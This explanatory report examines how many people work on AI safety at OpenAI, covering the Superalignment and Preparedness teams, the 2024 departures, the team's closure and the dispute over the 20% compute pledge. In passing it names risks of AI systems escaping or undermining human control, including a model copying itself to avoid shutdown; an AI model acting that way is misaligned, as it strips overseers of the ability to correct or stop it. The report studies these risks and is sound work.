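# How many people work on AI safety at OpenAI, and how many left in 2024

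## What OpenAI's safety teams do and what a headcount counts

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has never published a regular count of its safety staff, the employees trying to keep its AI systems from doing harm. Outsiders rely on scattered figures: about 20 people in one team in mid-2023, a former employee's estimate that about 30 staff had shrunk to about 16 by August 2024, and about 200 according to court testimony in May 2026. These figures cover different groups of people, so together they don't show a collapse followed by a more than tenfold recovery.

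OpenAI sells AI to consumers and businesses. It had more than 9 million paying business users when it announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Its stated mission, set out in its Charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits OpenAI to the research needed to make such systems safe.

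That research is called AGI safety, and it aims to keep future, much more capable AI systems from causing catastrophe, including by escaping human control. OpenAI has employed many researchers on it since its founding, according to the Fortune article *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Much of the work is alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives examples of failure, including an AI that acts on a user's behalf with harmful consequences nobody intended, and one that undermines human control.

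OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) makes the case for working on the safety of systems that do not exist yet. Companies now train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, expected that people could not reliably do this for systems much smarter than themselves, and they thought such systems could arrive within the decade. If they were right on both points, a company that waits for the dangerous system before looking for a better method will start too late. Researchers can start with current models, for instance by deliberately training one to misbehave and checking whether their tests catch it.

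Goldman reported in 2024 that the leading AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought worries about AGI were overhyped and AGI was still decades away.

### The range of safety work

*Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023), a talk given on 9 December 2023, offers a useful overview of OpenAI's safety work. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor who was then building the company's new Preparedness team, described safety as a spectrum. At one end were bad people exploiting OpenAI's own systems, which the Safety Systems team worked to stop. At the other end were bad AIs harming people, which the Superalignment team worked on. Preparedness covered the middle, which included bad people using AI to do harm and how their options for doing so change over time.

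The first and last of those descriptions are similar and differ mainly in scale. Preparedness dealt with catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. So Safety Systems would handle a swindler who writes phishing emails with ChatGPT, and Preparedness a group that wants a model's help with a biological weapon. The new team began with four kinds of risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act and copy themselves on their own. The last doesn't fit Madry's formula well, because a model could copy itself to avoid a shutdown without any bad person behind it. Here the work of Preparedness overlapped with that of Superalignment.

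Journalists who covered the plan that month distinguished the teams by time and by type of model. IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI* describes Safety Systems as working on existing problems, such as racist bias in a model's output, and Superalignment as working on an imagined future in which AI has completely outstripped human intelligence. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* also assigns current models to Safety Systems and possible threats from superintelligent AI to Superalignment. All the versions put the teams in the same order but differ slightly in what they assign to each. Madry's one-line description of Safety Systems doesn't cover biased answers, because these require no ill will from a user, although people on the team worked on them.

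The Decoder counted three teams working specifically on AI risks. The *Preparedness Framework* also names Security, Policy Research and Trustworthy AI as teams that Preparedness would work with, so the number of safety teams depends on whether teams like these are included. Madry gave the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) to a US Senate forum three days before his talk. In it, he called the work on catastrophic risk one piece of a larger effort that also includes work on bias, hallucination (a model's false statements), misuse, alignment and security.

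Policy work is the hardest to place on his spectrum. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's Policy Research team and then a team called AGI Readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he explained that "readiness" meant both whether OpenAI is fit to handle increasingly powerful AI and whether the rest of the world is fit to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. His teams started the company's programme of external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and drove its first system cards, the reports on risks and tests that it publishes with a model. They also published research on regulation and on the control of computing hardware. None of this is technical alignment research, but working out when it is safe to release a powerful model is plainly work on the dangers of AGI, so anyone who counts safety staff has to decide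 whether to include the people who do it.

### Narrow and broad counts

Some counts of OpenAI's safety staff are narrow and include only people who work on AGI safety. Broader counts cover everyone on the teams the company classes as safety, including those who work on current products.

The engineer in OpenAI's job posting *Software Engineer, AI Safety* builds systems that detect abuse and moderate content, and responds to incidents on the platform as they happen. OpenAI wanted someone with a background in content safety, fraud or abuse, or an enthusiasm for what it called "present-day" AI safety. This engineer belongs in the broad count but not the narrow one. The same is true of the engineer in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*, who writes internal tools for protecting users in areas such as mental health.

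OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* role belongs in both. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The researcher has to anticipate risks that "might exist in the future, but might not exist now". The researcher in the *Researcher, Misalignment Research* role also has to understand the risks of misaligned AGI long before they can do harm.

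OpenAI filed all four of these jobs under Safety Systems. Because that department includes both the content moderator and the person who studies future AGI, an outsider could not work out a narrow count from its size alone. Other departments also employ safety staff. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* describes a post in a separate Alignment department. The manager in OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* serves that same team but comes under Research Program Management, so a count by department would probably miss this person.

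Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, gave the broad count of about 200 in the May 2026 testimony. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the court case, he named safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy (which writes the document on how OpenAI's models should behave) and other teams that carry out investigations. Much of these groups' work is on products already in use, so his total is not comparable with a former employee's estimate of the people working on AGI safety alone.

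The narrow count also has a weakness, because its boundary is a matter of judgement. Goldman pointed out that some of the best methods for controlling today's models came from people working on AGI safety, so one researcher may serve both purposes. The Preparedness team's work falls on both sides of the boundary, since OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* assigned it everything from near-future models to those with AGI-level abilities. The company has also come to doubt that there is a boundary. OpenAI says that it once thought of AGI as a sudden break and now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems. It sorts the possible failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society, and holds that each includes both present and speculative risks. On that view, almost any safety employee could claim to be working on AGI. A sceptic could answer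 that this claim is too easy to make, and that a content moderator does nothing about a system that evades human control. Two people could honestly reach different narrow counts from the same staff list, so a narrow figure means little unless readers know who made it and what rule they used.

### People who leave and people who move

Once the group is fixed, its size changes according to simple bookkeeping:

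staff at the end = staff at the start − people who left the company + people hired ± people moved between teams

The last term is positive for people who transfer in and negative for people who transfer out. Outsiders seldom see these transfers, but they often learn about resignations because the people leaving announce them.

Take an invented team of 10 people who all work on AGI safety. The company closes the team. Three people leave the company and seven move to other teams, and nobody new arrives. The team's size is now 10 − 3 + 0 − 7 = 0. Suppose that six of the seven carry on with much the same research in their new teams, all of which the company classes as safety, while the seventh goes over to content moderation in Safety Systems. Every figure below is then correct:

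| What someone measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the team | 10 | 0 |
| These people in a narrow count | 10 | 6 |
| These people in a broad count | 10 | 7 |
| Share of the original 10 still at the company | 100% | 70% |

A critic could say that OpenAI had eliminated its AGI safety team, and a spokesperson could reply that most of its members were still doing the same work. Both statements could be true, because transferring people to other safety teams empties the original team without changing a broad count of safety staff.

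The bottom row of the table shows retention, the share of a fixed group of people who are still employed later, ignoring new hires. Retention and size can move in opposite directions. If the company in the example now hires four more researchers for AGI safety, the narrow count returns to 10, but retention stays at 70% because none of the new hires belonged to the original group. Size is the better guide to how much work a company can do now. Retention is the better guide to lost experience, and low retention may be a sign of discontent, although people also leave for reasons unrelated to their employer's conduct. If a company replaced everyone who had resigned in protest, it could truthfully report that its safety staff had not shrunk.

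The word "left" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that someone left a team or left the company. When Brundage resigned and the AGI Readiness team closed, its economic researchers, who had been a sub-team of AGI Readiness until shortly before, were moving to the company's new chief economist. Brundage wrote that the remaining members would join various other teams and that some of the projects would go to a new team called Mission Alignment. The team's size fell to zero, but the closure itself didn't require anyone except its leader to leave OpenAI. Its effect on the amount of readiness work is harder to tell, because people who join another team may or may not keep working on the same subject.

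A company can also announce a new safety team without employing more people on safety, if it fills the team with internal transfers. OpenAI did some of this in July 2023, when it drew the first members of the Superalignment team from its previous alignment team and other parts of the company, while also advertising for new researchers. OpenAI said it expected many other teams to contribute to the same problem, so the size of the new team would not equal the number of people working on it.

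## The teams in 2023: about 20 people on superalignment and a new preparedness team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 without giving its size. The usual figure comes from Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. That month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Leike put the team at "about 20-ish people" and said it might have 30 by the end of the year. He thought it was unlikely to grow beyond a hundred before mid-2027, the end of the four years OpenAI had allowed for the work.

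The person in charge estimated the first number from memory and rounded it, so the team may have been a few people larger or smaller. The other two numbers are forecasts.

### Why Leike expected a small team

A hundred people is a low ceiling for what OpenAI called one of the most important unsolved technical problems of the time. Leike could set it that low because he expected AI to do most of the work. His team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, check that it was trustworthy, and run a great many copies of it. Leike talked of "millions of virtual people", who would work out how to align AI much smarter than humans. A company can add AI researchers just by buying more chips, which is faster than recruiting people.

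Leike pictured the AI taking over one kind of task after another from everybody, rather than replacing his colleagues one by one, while people concentrated on whatever was left. Some of the tasks were ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and reading the results. He expected the field as a whole to automate these, because everyone who builds AI needs them. His own team would have to automate the rest, which included deciding what to study and which experiments would improve people's ability to check an AI's work.

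Leike told Filan that AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks for a really large gain. If people's time is the only limit and AI takes over a share *a* of equally long tasks, each person's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Output only doubles at 50%, but it rises a hundredfold at 99%, so 30 people could do the work of 3,000. This best case assumes that people spend no time checking the AI's work. Leike wanted people to stay in control of the research even after they could no longer follow all of it, which would take some of their time.

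Filan argued that an AI able to do this research would have to be creative, good at planning and well informed about how AI systems go wrong, much like the dangerous system the team wanted to make safe. By the time anyone could trust it, there might be little left for it to solve. Leike replied that nobody knew in what order models would acquire these skills. He also thought an AI could be very useful without long-term goals if people gave it small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole project. Leike answered that people could describe the wider aims to the AI and judge each suggestion as it came, so they would not have to train it on the outcome of a four-year project.

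Leike also argued for automation on the grounds that far more people were working to make AI more capable than to align it, and he thought the smaller group would gain more if both could automate their work equally. Whether it would depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 20 people work on alignment and 200 on capabilities. If AI multiplies the output of both groups by 100, alignment still gets a tenth as much work as capabilities. If each group receives 10,000 virtual researchers instead, the two end up almost level. In the second case, the amount of work each group can do depends largely on its share of computing power and hardly at all on its human staff, which is why the plan relied so heavily on OpenAI's pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to alignment.

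None of these virtual researchers existed in 2023. Leike's group had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it not smart enough to help much. He hoped to know within two years which techniques could align an automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building one within three. Until then, the team's 20 or so people had to do the research themselves.

### The division of the older alignment team

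Few of those 20 can have been new to OpenAI, since the first members came from its existing staff and Leike gave his figure within weeks of the announcement. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, passed on a sceptical listener's question about how much computing power, staff and funding OpenAI was really adding to alignment, and whether it was adding much more to capabilities. Leike called the computing power a very large step up from what alignment had received before, but he gave no comparison of staff numbers.

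Leike told Filan that the older team had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on OpenAI's most capable models, chiefly GPT-4, while "scalable alignment" studied problems that would arise only with future systems. Then ChatGPT became a big product, and making a model pleasant to use took a lot of work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Leike said the alignment team was never the place for that work. Many other teams took over practical alignment, which by July 2023 involved "probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds of people", and scalable alignment became Superalignment.

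The new team's research shows how different the two halves' work had become. One group, led by Collin Burns, investigated whether a model that learns from easy questions will also get hard ones right. The researchers took existing sets of questions, counted a question as easy if a small model could answer it, and looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the whole set. The result matters for future AI because people may be able to check only its easier answers. It does little to make ChatGPT more helpful in the short term, although Leike hoped his team's methods would be useful on GPT-5 and saw that as a test of whether the work was any good.

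In July 2023, Wiblin asked Leike whether the people working on alignment numbered in the hundreds or the thousands. "It depends on your count", Leike said, estimating that OpenAI had about 20 people on Superalignment and probably more than 100 if all the RLHF work was included. He added that only three or perhaps five people had been doing RLHF two years earlier. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI staffers responsible for safety are jumping ship*, so his two figures come to about 3% and probably at least 13% of the company.

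It is debatable whether the larger number counts safety staff at all. OpenAI's alignment researchers did this work before ChatGPT made it a commercial priority, and the same kind of training teaches a model to refuse to help with crimes. But a model that does what its users want is also easier to sell, and some critics regard RLHF as a way of making AI more capable. Leike disagreed, telling Wiblin that RLHF mostly brings out skills a model already has, and that for GPT-3 it used less than 2% of the computing power of the initial training. This is a good reason to call RLHF alignment, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer who uses it to make a chatbot more pleasant is working on safety.

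Leike's larger number counts people involved in a kind of work, whatever team they belonged to, while the broad count of 200 in Zico Kolter's testimony covers the members of particular safety teams. Leike's number includes product engineers whom OpenAI may never have classed as safety staff, and he did not say how much of their time the work took up. It leaves out people doing other safety work, such as policy research and computer security.

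A count of everyone working on AGI safety at OpenAI in mid-2023 would have exceeded the 20 people on Superalignment, though nobody published such a count at the time. OpenAI's governance team was already studying how to test models for dangerous abilities, Leike told Filan. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who made the August 2024 estimate, had joined OpenAI in 2022 and was a governance researcher, according to Goldman.

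### Whether Superalignment reached 30

Leike expected to hire at least 10 people for the team by the end of 2023, which would have brought it to the 30 he had forecast if nobody left. 80,000 Hours published the interview in August, but Wiblin recorded it about two weeks after the July announcement, so Leike was restating the same plan, not reporting how recruiting had gone.

The team was looking for research engineers, research scientists and research managers. Leike did not require a doctorate or experience in alignment, and thought newcomers might bring a fresh view of the problem. Recruits could therefore include OpenAI's own capabilities researchers.

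No published figure gives the superalignment team's size at the end of 2023. The nearest one dates from May 2024, after both leaders, Leike and Sutskever, had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI told the remaining members about the team's closure and said it would move them to other work. He put the number at "about 25 people", but his wording leaves it unclear whether this counts only the remaining members or the whole team, including the two leaders.

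If the 25 were those who remained, the team had come close to Leike's forecast. The two leaders bring the total to 27, and Gizmodo also names Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders as members who quit. If both left before the team closed, at least 29 people had belonged to it at some point, though perhaps not all at once, because some of the 25 may have joined in 2024. If Kahn meant the whole team, it may have peaked well below 30. Either way, it had grown by perhaps five to ten people since July but was still far from the hundred that Leike had treated as an upper limit.

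### The founding of Preparedness

In October 2023 OpenAI announced the Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Mądry. It worked on catastrophic risk, which placed it between Safety Systems and Superalignment. The team had to find out what new models could do, test them for dangerous abilities, red-team them internally and forecast how the risks would grow. In his Senate statement that December, Mądry described a separate line of work on "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody at the company had yet thought to track.

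Preparedness also had to write and maintain rules for what OpenAI would do with the results. The company published these rules in December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*, Madry's team would rate the most advanced unreleased models as low, medium, high or critical on each type of risk, try to reduce the dangers it found, and measure whether its changes had worked. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or low. The team would report every month to an internal advisory group, which would send recommendations to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and to the board. Altman and his managers could decide whether to release a model, but the board could reverse their decision.

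Madry said in his December talk that the advisory group would include people from product and research as well as from the three safety teams. Some employees would therefore have a say in safety decisions without being counted as safety staff.

The new team built on existing work. OpenAI's governance team was already working on tests for dangerous abilities in July, and Madry told Bloomberg that the December rules formalised many processes the company already followed. Some of the safety work that looked new in October was probably earlier work under a new name, and some of the people may have moved with it. Others were newcomers, including Madry, who was on leave from MIT and, according to IBJ, had joined OpenAI only that year.

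IBJ reported that the preparedness team would hire AI researchers, computer scientists, policy professionals and national security experts from outside the AI world, and that it had begun talks with the US agency that oversees nuclear technology. Madry was looking for people who could think like an attacker and ask how to be "most ingenious in my evilness". OpenAI also ran a contest for ideas about how someone might misuse AI to catastrophic effect. It offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credit for using its models, and said it would look for recruits among the best entrants. Hundreds of people entered, and the winning ideas included tampering with patients' medicine doses and causing plane crashes by interfering with radio frequencies. OpenAI's account of the results mentions no hires.

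There is no reliable figure for the size of Preparedness in 2023. OpenAI gave none when it announced the team, nor did Madry in his Senate statement or his talk, and neither Bloomberg nor IBJ reported one. An OpenAI employee who advertised the team's vacancies online that autumn praised two early members, Tejal and Kevin. In December Madry mentioned Kevin and a colleague called Todor, presumably the Todor Markov whom Goldman later listed among the AGI safety researchers who had left. With Madry, that makes at least four people who worked on the team in its first months. He told his audience that he needed more, but didn't say how many. Any estimate of OpenAI's AGI safety staff at the end of 2023 therefore has to add an unknown number for Preparedness to the 20 to 30 people on Superalignment.

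## Departures and the end of superalignment, February to August 2024

Between February and August 2024, OpenAI lost both leaders of the Superalignment team, the man who took over alignment research after them, and four other people who worked or had worked on AGI safety. It also closed the team, but most of the members moved to other jobs at the company.

These events followed a struggle over who ran the company. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit arm, on which Sutskever sat, fired Sam Altman. Employees rebelled, and the company soon rehired him. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and he left the board. According to Kahn, Sutskever never returned to work, although he remained an employee until May.

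### Who left

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Date in 2024 | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment | 15 February | Resigned |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | By April | Dismissed |
| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning research, earlier on the safety team | By April | Dismissed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April | Resigned |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | Announced 14 May | Resigned |
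| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-leader of Superalignment | Announced 14 May | Resigned |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, in charge of alignment from May | Early August | Resigned |

Saunders announced his resignation online and answered "no comment" when someone asked why he had quit. Kokotajlo told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly.

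The two dismissals are harder to interpret. The Information reported in April, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It could not establish what that information was. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its technology "egregiously insufficient". He said that he sent it to some board members after a serious security incident, and that HR gave him a formal warning.

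Several months later the company fired him over a different document, on safety and security measures, which he had shared with outside researchers. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that the company had itself published a four-year goal for solving alignment. He also said that OpenAI told him he was fired rather than given another warning because of the earlier memo, and that a lawyer had asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. Because he was fired, he belongs in a count of safety researchers who left but not in a count of those who resigned in protest.

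Sutskever's departure was the most prominent and seemed the friendliest. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that he announced it on Tuesday 14 May, endorsed the company's leaders and said he was confident they would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. Within hours, Leike posted only "I resigned", and he explained why on Friday 17 May. Kahn dates Leike's resignation to that Friday, but Hetzner reported it on the Wednesday.

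Silence or politeness is weak evidence that someone left content. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise the company or acknowledge that the clause existed. If they broke it, the company could take back equity they had already earned, and anyone who refused to sign would also lose that equity. Kokotajlo refused, which helps explain why he could speak when others did not. After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that it was correcting its paperwork.

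Journalists disagreed slightly on how many safety researchers had left by mid-May. Vox counted at least seven since November 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. Its list has the first six people in the table plus Cullen O'Keefe, who had resigned. Kahn counted at least six besides Sutskever and Leike, for a total of at least eight. Two of the people on Vox's list are debatable, because O'Keefe worked on policy and legal questions and Izmailov had moved from safety to reasoning by the time OpenAI fired him. Excluding both would leave five.

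### How OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI confirmed the closure on 17 May. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the Superalignment group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a separate unit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said this change had begun "weeks ago".

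If that is right, OpenAI started breaking up the team while Leike was still running it, so the resignations of 14 May did not trigger the breakup. According to Kahn, the company did not tell the remaining members that it was disbanding the team until Leike had resigned. Both accounts can be true if managers began moving people or projects before announcing the team's end. Leike did not list the reorganisation among his reasons for leaving, so it is unclear whether it contributed to his decision.

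Reports of where the members went are vague. Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information that OpenAI had folded them into its broader research arm, while The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* reports that their work was going into general safety research. The difference affects a headcount, because a researcher who joins a team that builds more capable models may drop out of even the broad count while still spending half the week on alignment.

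Four known members of Superalignment had left OpenAI by the time the team closed, or five if Izmailov counts as one. Unless other departures went unreported, that is roughly one in six of the people who had ever belonged to it, going by Kahn's figure for the team's size. The rest were still OpenAI employees when the team's headcount fell to zero. Headcounts also don't show whether people are active in their roles. Kahn's sources said Sutskever played no part in directing the team after November, but a staff list from that winter would still have included him as a leader.

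In late May OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. Holmes described it as Altman and three other directors, whose task was to advise the board on safety. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team under Altman with the same charge as the old one. That is misleading about staffing, because the committee did not replace a research team of about 25 people.

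### Leike's criticism and the shortage of computing power

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported this the same day. Earlier that week, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a lifelike spoken conversation.

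He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models. He also complained that it was neglecting subjects that were largely the work of other teams, including security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society. He worried that these problems were hard and that the company was not on course to solve them, but he did not say that it was about to release something catastrophic.

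He wrote that his own team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team needed it to run large experiments and, later, to run copies of its planned automated researcher.

Kahn reported on 21 May that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had pledged in July 2023. OpenAI divided its computing power among teams every quarter, and between these reviews a team could ask for more for a new project. The sources said that managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

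The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage started. Five said that it got worse after the fight over Altman's job, and that with Sutskever gone, no one on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. If so, the team's access had depended on his standing with management. The sixth said that the team had been short of chips from the beginning, which would mean that OpenAI was giving the team too few even while its chief scientist led it.

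Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and some may have sympathised with Leike. But they agreed on the central point, and Leike complained of a shortage under his own name. Neither OpenAI nor the two executives answered Kahn's questions. The sources' account also fits a later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found that the team had received only 1–2% of computing power, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

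### What the 20% pledge meant

Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 depends on what it had promised. In July 2023, it announced that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate this. The source gave three possible schedules.

Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. If the pledge meant 20% every year, alignment would get 80 units over the four years. If it meant 5% a year, alignment would get only 20. OpenAI could also have delivered most of those 20 units late, for instance 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth.

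The team lasted about ten months. In that time it should have received nearly 17 units if the pledge meant 20% every year, about 4 if it meant 5%, and less than 1 on the late schedule. An allocation of 1–2% would clearly have broken the promise under either of the first two readings. On the late schedule, OpenAI would still have had until mid-2027 to keep the promise, but it would have been nearly worthless to the team, which needed the computing power early to have an automated researcher mostly built within three years.

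A late schedule would also have taken only a small share of OpenAI's computing power, because the pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If its computing power doubled every year, OpenAI would have 800 units a year by mid-2026, and the 17 still owed would be about 2% of that. Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have, a far larger commitment.

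There was also a dispute over who was supposed to receive the computing power. On 22 July 2024, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was spending. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company continued to uphold the commitment and had always meant it to cover safety work across the company, not one team. He did not say how much computing power safety work had received.

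Altman repeated the point in a post dated 1 August, which NDTV (2024) reproduces. He wrote that at least 20% of computing power would go to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

Kwon's account only partly matches OpenAI's July 2023 announcement. In the summary at the top, OpenAI introduced the new team and dedicated the computing power "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. The body of the text gives Kwon more support. OpenAI dedicated the computing power there to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its chief bet in basic research and said it expected many teams to contribute. So the company had left itself room to give some of the 20% to other teams. But the computing power was still meant for aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI described its work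 on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse and bias, as additional and already under way.

Altman's version widened the pledge from AGI safety to safety in general, which is also the difference between a narrow and a broad count of safety staff. Under his wording, the computing power OpenAI used to detect abuse on ChatGPT could count towards the 20%, although the company would have needed it anyway to run its product. Unlike Kwon's letter, his version also left out that the 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which makes the promise sound bigger.

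### OpenAI's reply

Altman first replied to Leike briefly, thanking him, saying he was sad to see him go, and agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. On 18 May, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, posted a longer reply that he and Altman had both signed (*Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*).

They began with the company's record, saying that OpenAI had warned the world about the risks of AGI as well as its promise, called for international governance before that was popular, and helped pioneer methods of testing AI for catastrophic risks. They said it had done much work to release GPT-4 safely, and had since kept improving the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring of abuse. In 2023 it had adopted the Preparedness Framework to make its precautions more systematic as its models became more powerful.

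They expected that in the future people would use systems that combine several models with software tools and can act on a user's behalf. They said making these systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including on scalable oversight, or supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. This had been one of Superalignment's main subjects. They did not yet know when OpenAI would meet its own safety standard for releasing such systems, and said it would be fine if that delayed releases. Because nobody can imagine every future scenario, they wanted rigorous testing, strong security, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They also promised to continue safety research on different timescales.

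Kahn read this as a shift in emphasis from theories about how to control future models to testing the ones in development. A serious argument for that shift is that researchers who study a system that does not exist have to guess how it will behave and may spend years on a danger that never appears, while those who test a real model soon find out when they are wrong. Leike's team had accepted part of this argument, since it ran its experiments on existing models. But it started early because tests that depend on human judgement may stop working just when a model becomes dangerous, and the reply did not address that problem.

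The reply also did not answer Leike's most concrete complaint. It did not mention computing power, the 20% pledge or the closure of the team. OpenAI's willingness to delay releases was a meaningful commitment, but the company set no date or test that would let outsiders tell whether it had kept that commitment.

### The case for merging safety with other research

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it closed Superalignment because integrating the group would help the company achieve its safety goals. Several AI safety experts told Holmes that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because a separate team can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Axios reported that Google and Meta had also broken up or dispersed safety teams and had argued that the work should take place throughout a company.

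OpenAI's history offers some support for placing safety researchers on other teams, since far more people worked on practical alignment after other teams had taken it over. A safety researcher on the team that trains a new model can also change the model while it is being built, instead of finding faults in it afterwards. The 20% pledge had done little to get the separate team computing power. Safety researchers on a large research project might get it more easily, because they would not have to compete with that project for chips.

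But practical alignment grew because it made ChatGPT better, which every product team had reason to want. A research group with a model to finish has much less reason to spend time on the problems of future systems. Critics told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety and influence over decisions. Holmes thought scepticism was justified for OpenAI in particular, because the new structure appeared to give Altman more direct power.

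Merging the teams also makes the argument hard to test. While Superalignment existed, journalists could ask how many people and chips it had, and the answer about chips was embarrassing for OpenAI. Once its members had dispersed, OpenAI could say that more people than ever were contributing to alignment, and outsiders could not check the claim by looking at a single team.

### Schulman's three months in charge

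Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a less flattering explanation for the team's end. He wrote that people who share a distorted belief in a coming evil push one another towards ever more extreme views, until their employer sidelines them and they leave. The Decoder raised the milder possibility that OpenAI's managers had concluded that the danger from AGI was exaggerated and had therefore cut the team's resources.

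The choice of Leike's successor, John Schulman, counts against that theory. Schulman, a co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT, thought AGI might be possible within two or three years. He said that if it came much sooner than expected, OpenAI might want to slow training and release until it was sure it could handle the system safely. He also suggested common rules for AI companies, including a possible pause. The managers who decided how to divide the chips may not have shared his views, but OpenAI had put someone who took AGI seriously in charge of alignment.

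Schulman held the job for less than three months. In early August he left for Anthropic, a rival AI company where Leike was already working. He said he was leaving "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). He made no complaint about safety and said he was confident that OpenAI and his former teams would thrive without him. Altman thanked him warmly. Still, Schulman was in charge of alignment and left to work on it at a competitor, which is some evidence that merging alignment into the main research groups had not made OpenAI the best place for that work.

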